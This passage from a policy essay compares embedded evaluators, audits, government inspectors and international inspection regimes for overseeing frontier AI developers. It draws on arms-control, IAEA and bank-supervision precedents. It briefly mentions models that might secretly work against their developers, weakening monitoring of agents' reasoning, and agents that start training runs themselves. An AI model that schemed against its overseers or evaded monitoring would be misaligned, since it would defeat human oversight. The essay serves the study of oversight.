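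Developers have real secrets to protect, and these often overlap with the evidence about risk. METR's November report found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic had redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who commented on it, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

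Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, according to METR, the redacted material included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The public therefore received an alarming conclusion from a credible source, along with a warning that part of the evidence was missing. An official with access to the full report could at least have checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

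*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators disclose them. Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that the company had broken a promise, since there may be nothing to fix.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the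 real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

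OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the full statement, in which OpenAI also said it remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalising their contracts.

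Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to judge the dispute. It is still a problem for embedded evaluation because evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its employees need to know what they can safely tell an evaluator. A government inspector would face the same difficulty unless the law protected employees who answered questions.

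Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. It did not, but the contracts it announced in November tightly limited conversations with staff.

### OpenAI's November contracts

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo would spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR would look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and would test the monitoring system. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models during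 training.

The assessors can see much more than an outside tester can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

These terms still fall well short of employee-like access. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read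 the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This could keep out rumours, but it gives the company some control over testimony against it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It can also explain the effect of any redactions, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer test.

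Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, and the assessors' assignments are temporary or tied to particular projects. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access to all relevant staff and documents.

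### Who pays, selects and removes the evaluator

The main objection to private evaluators is that the companies they examine have too much power over them. Developers now decide which evaluators to admit, if any, and on what terms. They may also pay the evaluators, and they can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so.

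There is some evidence that needing a developer's invitation affects what evaluators write, even when the developer makes no threat. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

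Leicht's main reply is a government mandate. He thinks evaluators will be bolder once developers can no longer choose whether to admit them. This seems right, but a developer that must accept some evaluator could still choose a lenient one, and Hughes criticises the Frontier Act for this reason. Leicht would also rotate evaluators and develop more evaluation organisations. He thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job, Apollo is making progress, and the others are still far from it. Rotation will not achieve much until more of these organisations are ready.

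He accepts that some social closeness would remain, so the government would have to oversee the evaluators, which would require some of the expertise he says it lacks. He thinks checking evaluators is easier than checking training runs. That is probably true, so private evaluation would reduce the government's staffing problem but not remove it.

Independent funding would solve the problem of developers paying their own evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic said in September that METR would use its own funds for embedded work at the company. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Control over access also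 gives developers leverage even when they pay nothing. METR, for example, had to accept OpenAI's limits on publication.

Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude evaluators who have too much to lose. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Goodfire is a difficult case under any such rules because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the company down. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent check.

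Expulsion is harder to prevent by contract, because the developer can let the contract expire. A statute that provided for public selection and a levy could also stop a developer from removing an evaluator without the government's consent. Evaluators with these protections would be almost as hard to dismiss as government inspectors and would differ from them mainly in who employed them. The case for keeping them private would then depend largely on whether their organisations can hire better people and get more candid answers from staff than a public agency could.

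## The case against standing government inspectors

Most opponents of standing government inspectors agree that outsiders should check what frontier developers do, but they object to giving the job to officials who stay inside the company. Some think audits can be enough and cost less, while others worry about how a government would use such close access. A separate problem is that the US Constitution often requires officials to get a warrant before they inspect a business.

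### The White House accord

The lightest alternative is for companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

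The companies committed to four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do, especially in cyber security, biology and chemistry, and try to prevent the models from hacking other systems unintentionally. An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator will check them too. An independent committee of each company's board will receive both sets of reports and make sure managers fix the problems.

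A company that breaks these commitments faces no legal penalty, although Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also lets companies choose their own auditors and methods, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hosting a team with employee-like access or by paying a consultant for a short review. Either way, the reports go to the company's board, and none of the four commitments gives officials a right to read them.

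The accord took effect without action by Congress, and it included Meta and xAI as well as the companies that had already promised to host evaluators. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could later become law. For now, though, the accord gives little assurance to anyone who doubts the companies' word.

### State and federal audit laws

Audits required by law are a more serious alternative. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that make large developers publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires a yearly third-party audit. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a bill in the state Assembly would add rules for "third party verifiers", whom developers would hire to check that they follow their own frameworks.

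Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers and that certified developers have a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and conflicts of interest.

The main proposal in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the federal testing centre, CAISI. These verifiers would examine each developer twice a year and whenever the centre's director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

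The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put the audit rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
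| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with access to unredacted records at any time |

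The yearly audit checks whether the company follows its own framework. The licensed verifier has a harder job because it must judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to keep both auditors and verifiers independent. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. Verifiers would have a reason to report problems in writing, because a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

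Congress has not passed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. The first version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier AI audits. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary under which stricter state laws would stand, but ten days later *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the full text was still unavailable. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as filling the gap left by the lack of a comprehensive federal law.

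If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Democrats will press for frontier safety rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

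### Whether audits are enough

Dean Ball's June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, makes the fullest case for audits. Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and, with Ramakrishnan, wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, thinks someone must check whether developers follow their safety plans and how they use AI to build more AI. He does not dismiss having government do this, but he prefers government-licensed private bodies.

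Like Leicht, he doubts agencies can pay enough to attract the experts. He also thinks auditors will have to invent new methods, perhaps including continuous audits by AI, and that agencies are poor at inventing them. Foreign regulators might also trust a private body more than a US government agency, which could spare American companies some duplicate checks abroad.

Certification could be powerful even if it were voluntary. The government could buy AI only from certified developers or give them some protection from lawsuits. Ball expects that large corporate customers would avoid uncertified developers and that insurers would be reluctant to cover them.

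Ball discloses two interests in this debate. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* adds an argument from competition. It traces the bill's approach to "regulatory markets", a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. A slow or incompetent verifier would lose clients, and a biased one would lose its licence. The weakness is that a developer will notice a slow or expensive verifier straight away, while the government may not discover that a verifier was lenient until after an accident.

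Ball concedes that the auditors would at first check companies against plans the companies had written themselves. But he argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan, that the developers are best placed to try, and that the auditors would learn from the work. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom author wants verification to go further from the start and compares it to crash-testing a car.

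The best reply to these arguments is that there are not yet enough auditors. ARI therefore wants government examiners to do all the work at first. Private verifiers would join them in each area of risk once the regulator had certified that there were enough good ones. Eventually, a developer would choose one verifier for each area and the government would assign a second. Officials would still do some examinations themselves, and only they would decide whether a company's framework met federal standards.

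The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point in its critique of OpenAI's federal plan. If Congress overrides state laws before audit methods exist and assessors are trained, the country could temporarily have no working system. Trahan's November revision would reduce this danger by preserving stricter state laws.

A shortage of methods would also hamper government inspectors, who have no better test for loss of control than anyone else. They could still do useful work without an agreed benchmark, such as discovering that nobody had read an alarm.

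The larger problem with this objection is that the strongest private alternative to inspectors also involves close oversight. Ball expects his auditors to be "deeply embedded within the labs", and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers see a very large developer's records at any time. A developer would probably find a licensed verifier under these terms almost as intrusive as an inspector, so cost is not much of a reason to prefer the private option. The Act's third tier would be unnecessary if occasional audits were enough.

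### How a government might misuse inspectors

Inspectors report to a government, and governments have political aims. Inspectors could pass on early news of a model that the White House might want to delay. They could be strict with one company and lenient with its rival. They could also influence research without giving orders, since managers might drop a project if an inspector kept asking why the company was pursuing it.

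The restrictions that officials placed on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 partly support this fear. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that a testing programme the government called voluntary had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including officials, knew the conditions for a licence. Officials had recently hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days.

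Ball accepts that the models raised real security concerns and objects mainly to arbitrary power. He also worries that restricting the best models to a few users would favour groups that are already powerful, including the federal government. He does not discuss resident inspectors directly, but officials who can block a release on unstated grounds would have even more leverage if they had staff inside the company.

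Political motives could also influence inspections. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to government purchases, but it shows that the administration is interested in the political content of models.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia that month after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. It reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly. Although the case did not involve a model release, it suggests that a president might also ask an inspector to be lenient with a particular company.

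The closest precedent comes from bank supervision. In 2022 and 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent private letters asking more than 20 banks to pause or hold off on crypto activities. The public saw the letters only after Coinbase, a crypto exchange, backed a lawsuit to obtain them. Crypto companies viewed the requests as a campaign to cut them off from banking, while defenders of the agency could point to real risks to the banks. Because supervision is confidential, outsiders could not judge at the time which account was right.

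Supporters of inspectors can reply that the government pressured Anthropic and OpenAI without having anyone inside, so keeping inspectors out has not prevented political interference. Officials who know little about a model may also be more inclined to block it completely when better-informed officials would have asked for a narrower safeguard.

A statute could limit the danger by publishing the grounds for intervention and allowing companies to challenge decisions in court. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Private verifiers would also be exposed to politics under the bill, because an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would grant and revoke their licences.

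This reply works well for formal orders but is weaker for quiet requests, because a developer that depends on the government for contracts and export permissions may prefer to comply and say nothing. Inspectors would at least need to record what they ask a company to do, and someone outside the executive branch would need to read the records. Without that, the political objection remains strong under any administration.

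### When US inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho refused to let in a workplace safety inspector. A federal statute allowed the inspector to enter without a warrant, but the Court sided with the owner.

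It also made the warrant fairly easy to get. An inspector only has to show a judge that the agency chose the company under a neutral plan, for example one that selects workplaces according to the dangers of their industry. The inspector does not need evidence that the company has broken the law.

The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections in these industries. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to serve that interest. The law must also provide a substitute for a warrant by notifying owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

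The Supreme Court kept the exception narrow in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hotel owners had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before complying. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels needed licences and followed many rules, but that was not enough to make them a fifth, and the Court saw nothing inherently dangerous about running one.

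### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

Congress has not passed a law that lets officials inspect AI developers on site, so no court has ruled on one. Frontier AI would probably not count as closely regulated today. The state laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which is less regulation than the hotels in *Patel* faced.

A detailed federal statute could change the answer. The argument that an industry is inherently dangerous is stronger for AI developers than for hotels, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face. The AI industry's youth would not necessarily rule out warrantless inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation could qualify. It gave nuclear power as an example of a newer industry that might need such inspections.

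The third condition in *Burger*, that the law limit inspectors' discretion, is harder to meet. Supporters value resident inspectors precisely because they can look at almost anything at any time and follow up whatever seems odd. The mining law set a minimum number of inspections a year, and if a mine operator refused entry, the government had to go to court and could not force its way in. A statute for AI could borrow the rule on refused entry and list the systems and records that inspectors may see.

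If the exception did not apply, the government could still get warrants for particular visits, but a warrant normally authorises only one inspection, so it is poorly suited to a permanent office. Records are easier to demand, because after *Patel* a statute could let supervisors request incident logs and test results as long as the developer could first object to a judge or another neutral official. Supervision that relies mostly on records and remote access therefore carries less legal risk than a permanent presence.

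### Consent, licences and private verifiers

Inspectors don't need a warrant if the company consents, and the government's testing agreements with developers already depend on consent. But a company can usually withdraw its consent. It might also claim later that its consent was never voluntary, for instance if officials had threatened to block a release unless it let inspectors in.

A licence offers a firmer basis for inspections without a warrant. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed officials to search a gun dealer's storeroom without one, partly because dealers who accept a federal licence know that inspections come with it. Wills's proposal, under which only supervised companies could train frontier models, would put AI developers in a similar position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and requires plant operators to provide office space for its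 resident inspectors.

Requiring a licence would not remove every constitutional objection to inspections, as *Patel* showed for hotels. Courts also limit how far the government can make people give up constitutional rights in return for permission. A licence condition that let inspectors examine how a developer trains and secures its models would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, because it serves the purpose of the licence, but one that also gave them access to the company's lobbying plans or its staff's political messages would be much more vulnerable.

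Using private verifiers would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment issue. The amendment restricts only the government, so an evaluator whom a company freely invites in raises no problem. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railway companies counted as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them, though it upheld the tests as reasonable. A developer could similarly argue that inspections by a verifier that federal law forced it to admit are government searches, especially if the verifier had access to its records at any time and a duty to report imminent dangers to the commerce secretary.

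## Inspectors from rival states to verify a slowdown

A US government inspector can tell American officials what OpenAI is doing, but China would have little reason to believe those officials' reports. This matters if the two countries ever agree to slow AI development, because each will suspect the other of continuing in secret.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that each country send inspectors into the other's AI companies, an arrangement it calls Whole-Lab Inspection. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. They published the proposal on 5 August, about a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on pacing automated AI research.

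### How inspectors would find a forbidden training run

The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to the company's communications, work logs, code repositories and records of computing use. This is far more access than OpenAI gives its embedded assessors, who reportedly cannot read its internal Slack messages.

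Choussat and Khoja think this access would be easy to arrange because, they say, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could search these records with AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones they trust, and then investigate anything suspicious themselves.

Suppose the two countries had banned using AI agents to develop better AI without human direction. Inspectors would start with the jobs using the most computation, since a large training run occupies much of a company's hardware for weeks or months. They would ask what each job was for, then check the answer against the code, the training data and the team's messages. They would notice if a company described a run as medical research but its data consisted of AI engineering tasks. They could also check how long agents worked without supervision, and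 whether an agent had started a training run itself.

The inspectors could then add up the computation accounted for in the records and compare the total with what the company's chips could have done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, points out that the more of a known stock of computing power inspectors can account for, the less is left for anything hidden. A company might try to split one forbidden run into a thousand small jobs, so the report proposes checking small jobs at random. A large project would need so many that a sample should catch some.

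False records are a bigger worry. Whole-Lab Inspection relies on monitoring systems that the company operates, and the company's government might be helping it cheat. A false log would have to match the code, the electricity use and what dozens of employees tell inspectors, which would be hard to keep up for months. But interviews are a weak check when the stakes are this high. The Oxford report warns that a government could keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation, or give the secret work only to people it trusted.

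### Undeclared data centres

Inspectors inside known companies would not see a project at an undeclared site. Choussat and Khoja propose counting chips to detect such projects. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could require them to hand over their production and sales records. Officials would compare the total with the number of chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

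This assumes that neither country can make many advanced chips in secret and that the records are nearly complete. The first assumption is fairly strong for now, because only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The second is weaker, because companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and some buyers will have resold or moved them.

Military data centres are another gap. According to the Oxford report, armed forces would probably resist revealing where all their chips are, because an enemy could then attack them. If an agreement exempted military sites, a government could move a forbidden run to one of them. Satellite images would not reveal the run, because they show roughly how large a data centre is but not what it is computing.

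### Starting before the technology is ready

Many people who want a slowdown expect it to depend on new technology. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argues that verification technologies could let the US and China pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. The most attractive tools would preserve privacy by showing that a company had kept a rule while revealing nothing else about its work.

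Choussat and Khoja would welcome such tools but do not want to wait for them. They acknowledge the sceptics' concern that a determined government could defeat the current versions, for instance by extracting the secret key from a chip or using a laser to alter its calculations. Fixing these weaknesses could take years. The Oxford report gives a more hopeful assessment of the technology, but says that serious work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale verification of AI rules.

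The best argument for the proposal is that human inspectors could start much sooner, and the slowdown they verified would give engineers time to build better tools. Choussat and Khoja accept that this doesn't make the politics any easier. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States take a more modest first step by using its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

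### Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged resident inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in December 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years.

On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors began work at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals where the Soviet Union assembled missiles. Twenty-two Soviet inspectors arrived in Utah the same day to watch a plant at Magna that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, describes the arrangement.

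The Americans stayed at first in a hotel in the city and later in a compound next to the Votkinsk plant, while the Soviet inspectors lived in a town about 13 kilometres from Magna. Neither team could go inside the plant it was monitoring. The inspectors watched the gates, or "portals", patrolled the perimeter, and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or one of its stages. This was difficult at Votkinsk because the plant still made the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed. Its first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, and the two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The most useful difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

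Americans could therefore weigh and measure the railcars and X-ray the canister to measure the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

The rules in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* let resident inspectors travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure and with their escorts' permission. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's consent, even after they left the job.

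The history of the X-ray equipment partly supports Choussat and Khoja. The inspectors started with visual checks and tape measures, and the X-ray system was not ready until early 1990. But the US government did not regard its monitoring as complete without the system, and the Soviet side disputed how it should work. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The US secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out a solution. The two governments had already agreed on the purpose of the inspections and most of the details, but they still needed senior officials to settle the dispute over the X-ray system.

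Monitoring under the treaty ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under a later treaty that did not allow X-ray imaging.

The INF inspections lasted through the collapse of the Soviet Union, which is good evidence that rivals can tolerate each other's resident inspectors. They are weaker evidence that such inspectors can detect hidden projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that from 2013 the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The inspectors had left 12 years earlier, so the dispute does not show that they failed. But even if they had stayed, a team at one plant's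 gate could not have seen a missile made elsewhere.

### Inspectors from an international agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a different precedent. Its inspectors work for an international body and check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. The agency's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons requires it to propose each inspector to the country by name, with details such as nationality and qualifications. The country can refuse an inspector or later object to one it had accepted, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. The agency's board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections, but it cannot simply force a country to admit someone.

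Routine inspections are also limited to records and "strategic points", where inspectors can measure material, take samples or check cameras and seals. The agency and the country choose these points in advance, after the agency has studied the plant's design. Together, the points should be enough for inspectors to track the nuclear material without access to the rest of the plant.

Inspectors with limited access have missed serious violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited declared facilities at Tuwaitha in Iraq while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. The agency later drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only in countries that accept it.

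Several people have proposed a similar agency for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. Countries would have a strong reason to join, because only those with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Critics object that AI is software, whereas nuclear material is physical. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, which inspectors can find and monitor.

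Belfield is right about the equipment, but counting chips does not show how they are being used. He is cautious about inspections and puts them last in his plan, after governments have agreed standards and tried remote monitoring. He also wants pilot projects to work out how to avoid spreading sensitive information.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compared 33 arms control treaties and found that those between two countries used inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. Whole-Lab Inspection is therefore fairly normal for a deal between the United States and China, at least in who employs the inspectors.

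Its emphasis on people inside the companies is more unusual. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty with many members rely first on remote monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and investigate anomalies elsewhere. Some of these investigations would start automatically, because countries are often reluctant to accuse a government that has a powerful ally.

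### Whether inspectors can check a training method without learning it

The hardest objection to Whole-Lab Inspection is that the inspectors would learn the methods they were checking. To tell whether a training run breaks a rule about training methods, they would have to read the code, look at the data and understand how the company scores the model's answers. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. An inspector who understood them well enough to recognise a violation could probably explain them to engineers in their own country, even without taking any files.

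Choussat and Khoja reply that AI developers have few secrets left to protect. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide Slack channels. Foreign governments can also bribe or coerce staff, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware. A country that tried to race ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway, so official inspectors would change little.

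Inspections would give away no new secrets if spies had already found everything an inspector might see, as the Oxford report agrees. But the report warns against expecting intelligence to be reliable or equally good on both sides, and Choussat and Khoja don't measure how much leaks. A spy may get fragments of a method months late, whereas an inspector would see the current version and the failed experiments that led to it, and could ask the people who built it to explain. The country with the better methods would therefore lose more by exchanging inspectors.

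The agreement would reduce this loss while it lasted, since a stolen method is less useful when neither country may use it. But the agreement might collapse. Either side could leave the INF Treaty with six months' notice, and American inspectors would have gone home knowing the dimensions of Soviet missiles. If an AI agreement ended the same way, each side's inspectors would leave with knowledge of how to train the other's models.

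For this reason, the precedents do not support the reply Choussat and Khoja give at the end of their article, that if inspectors could count nuclear warheads, they can check work logs. The INF inspectors could do their job without learning how to build a missile, because they only needed to measure a length from outside. The IAEA goes further and inspects plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges whose design is secret. Its inspectors can weigh the uranium and test samples to find out how enriched it is, without studying how the centrifuges work. A training run has no equivalent measurement that separates a permitted method from a forbidden one, since both may use the same chips and the same amount of electricity.

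Some rules would be much easier to check from outside. If the two countries limited the total computation in a training run, inspectors could mainly count chips and record how much they were used. The Oxford report is optimistic about this kind of visit, because someone walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, the equipment and its connections. Inspectors could also test a finished model to see whether it exceeded an agreed level of ability, much as nuclear inspectors sample enriched uranium. But they would learn of a violation only after training, and only if the company showed them the right model.

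Limits on computation are crude because smaller models can outperform larger ones, as o1-mini did in coding and mathematics. A ban on autonomous AI research would target the danger more precisely, but verifying it would require inspectors to read code and data closely, which would put secrets at risk.

Governments could reduce the risk but not remove it. The IAEA can examine especially sensitive plant designs at the country's own premises and leave the documents there. The Oxford report suggests that people could examine code, data and models inside tightly controlled facilities. It also describes cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that a company would calculate from its records and give to the inspectors. If the company later altered a record, the string would no longer match. Inspectors could therefore check a small random selection of records and, if those matched,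 have good evidence that the company had not rewritten the rest. They would still need another way to find work that the company never recorded.

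## Whether on-site supervision has made banks safer

Bank examiners are the precedent that supporters of embedded AI inspectors cite most often, and economists have tried to measure what they achieve. Comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would be misleading because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so closely watched banks could look riskier even if supervision worked. Manela (2018), a discussant of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, adds that a weak economy could increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. The better studies look for differences in supervision that have little to do with how risky a bank already was.

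### Extra attention and a sudden loss of examiners

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found such a difference in how the Federal Reserve divides up the country. Supervisors in each of its 12 districts give extra time to the largest banks there. A bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank tenth in another with more big banks, so two similar banks can get different amounts of attention. The researchers reported in Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, that supervisors recorded 15 to 50% more hours on the five largest banks in a district than on banks of similar size outside the top five.

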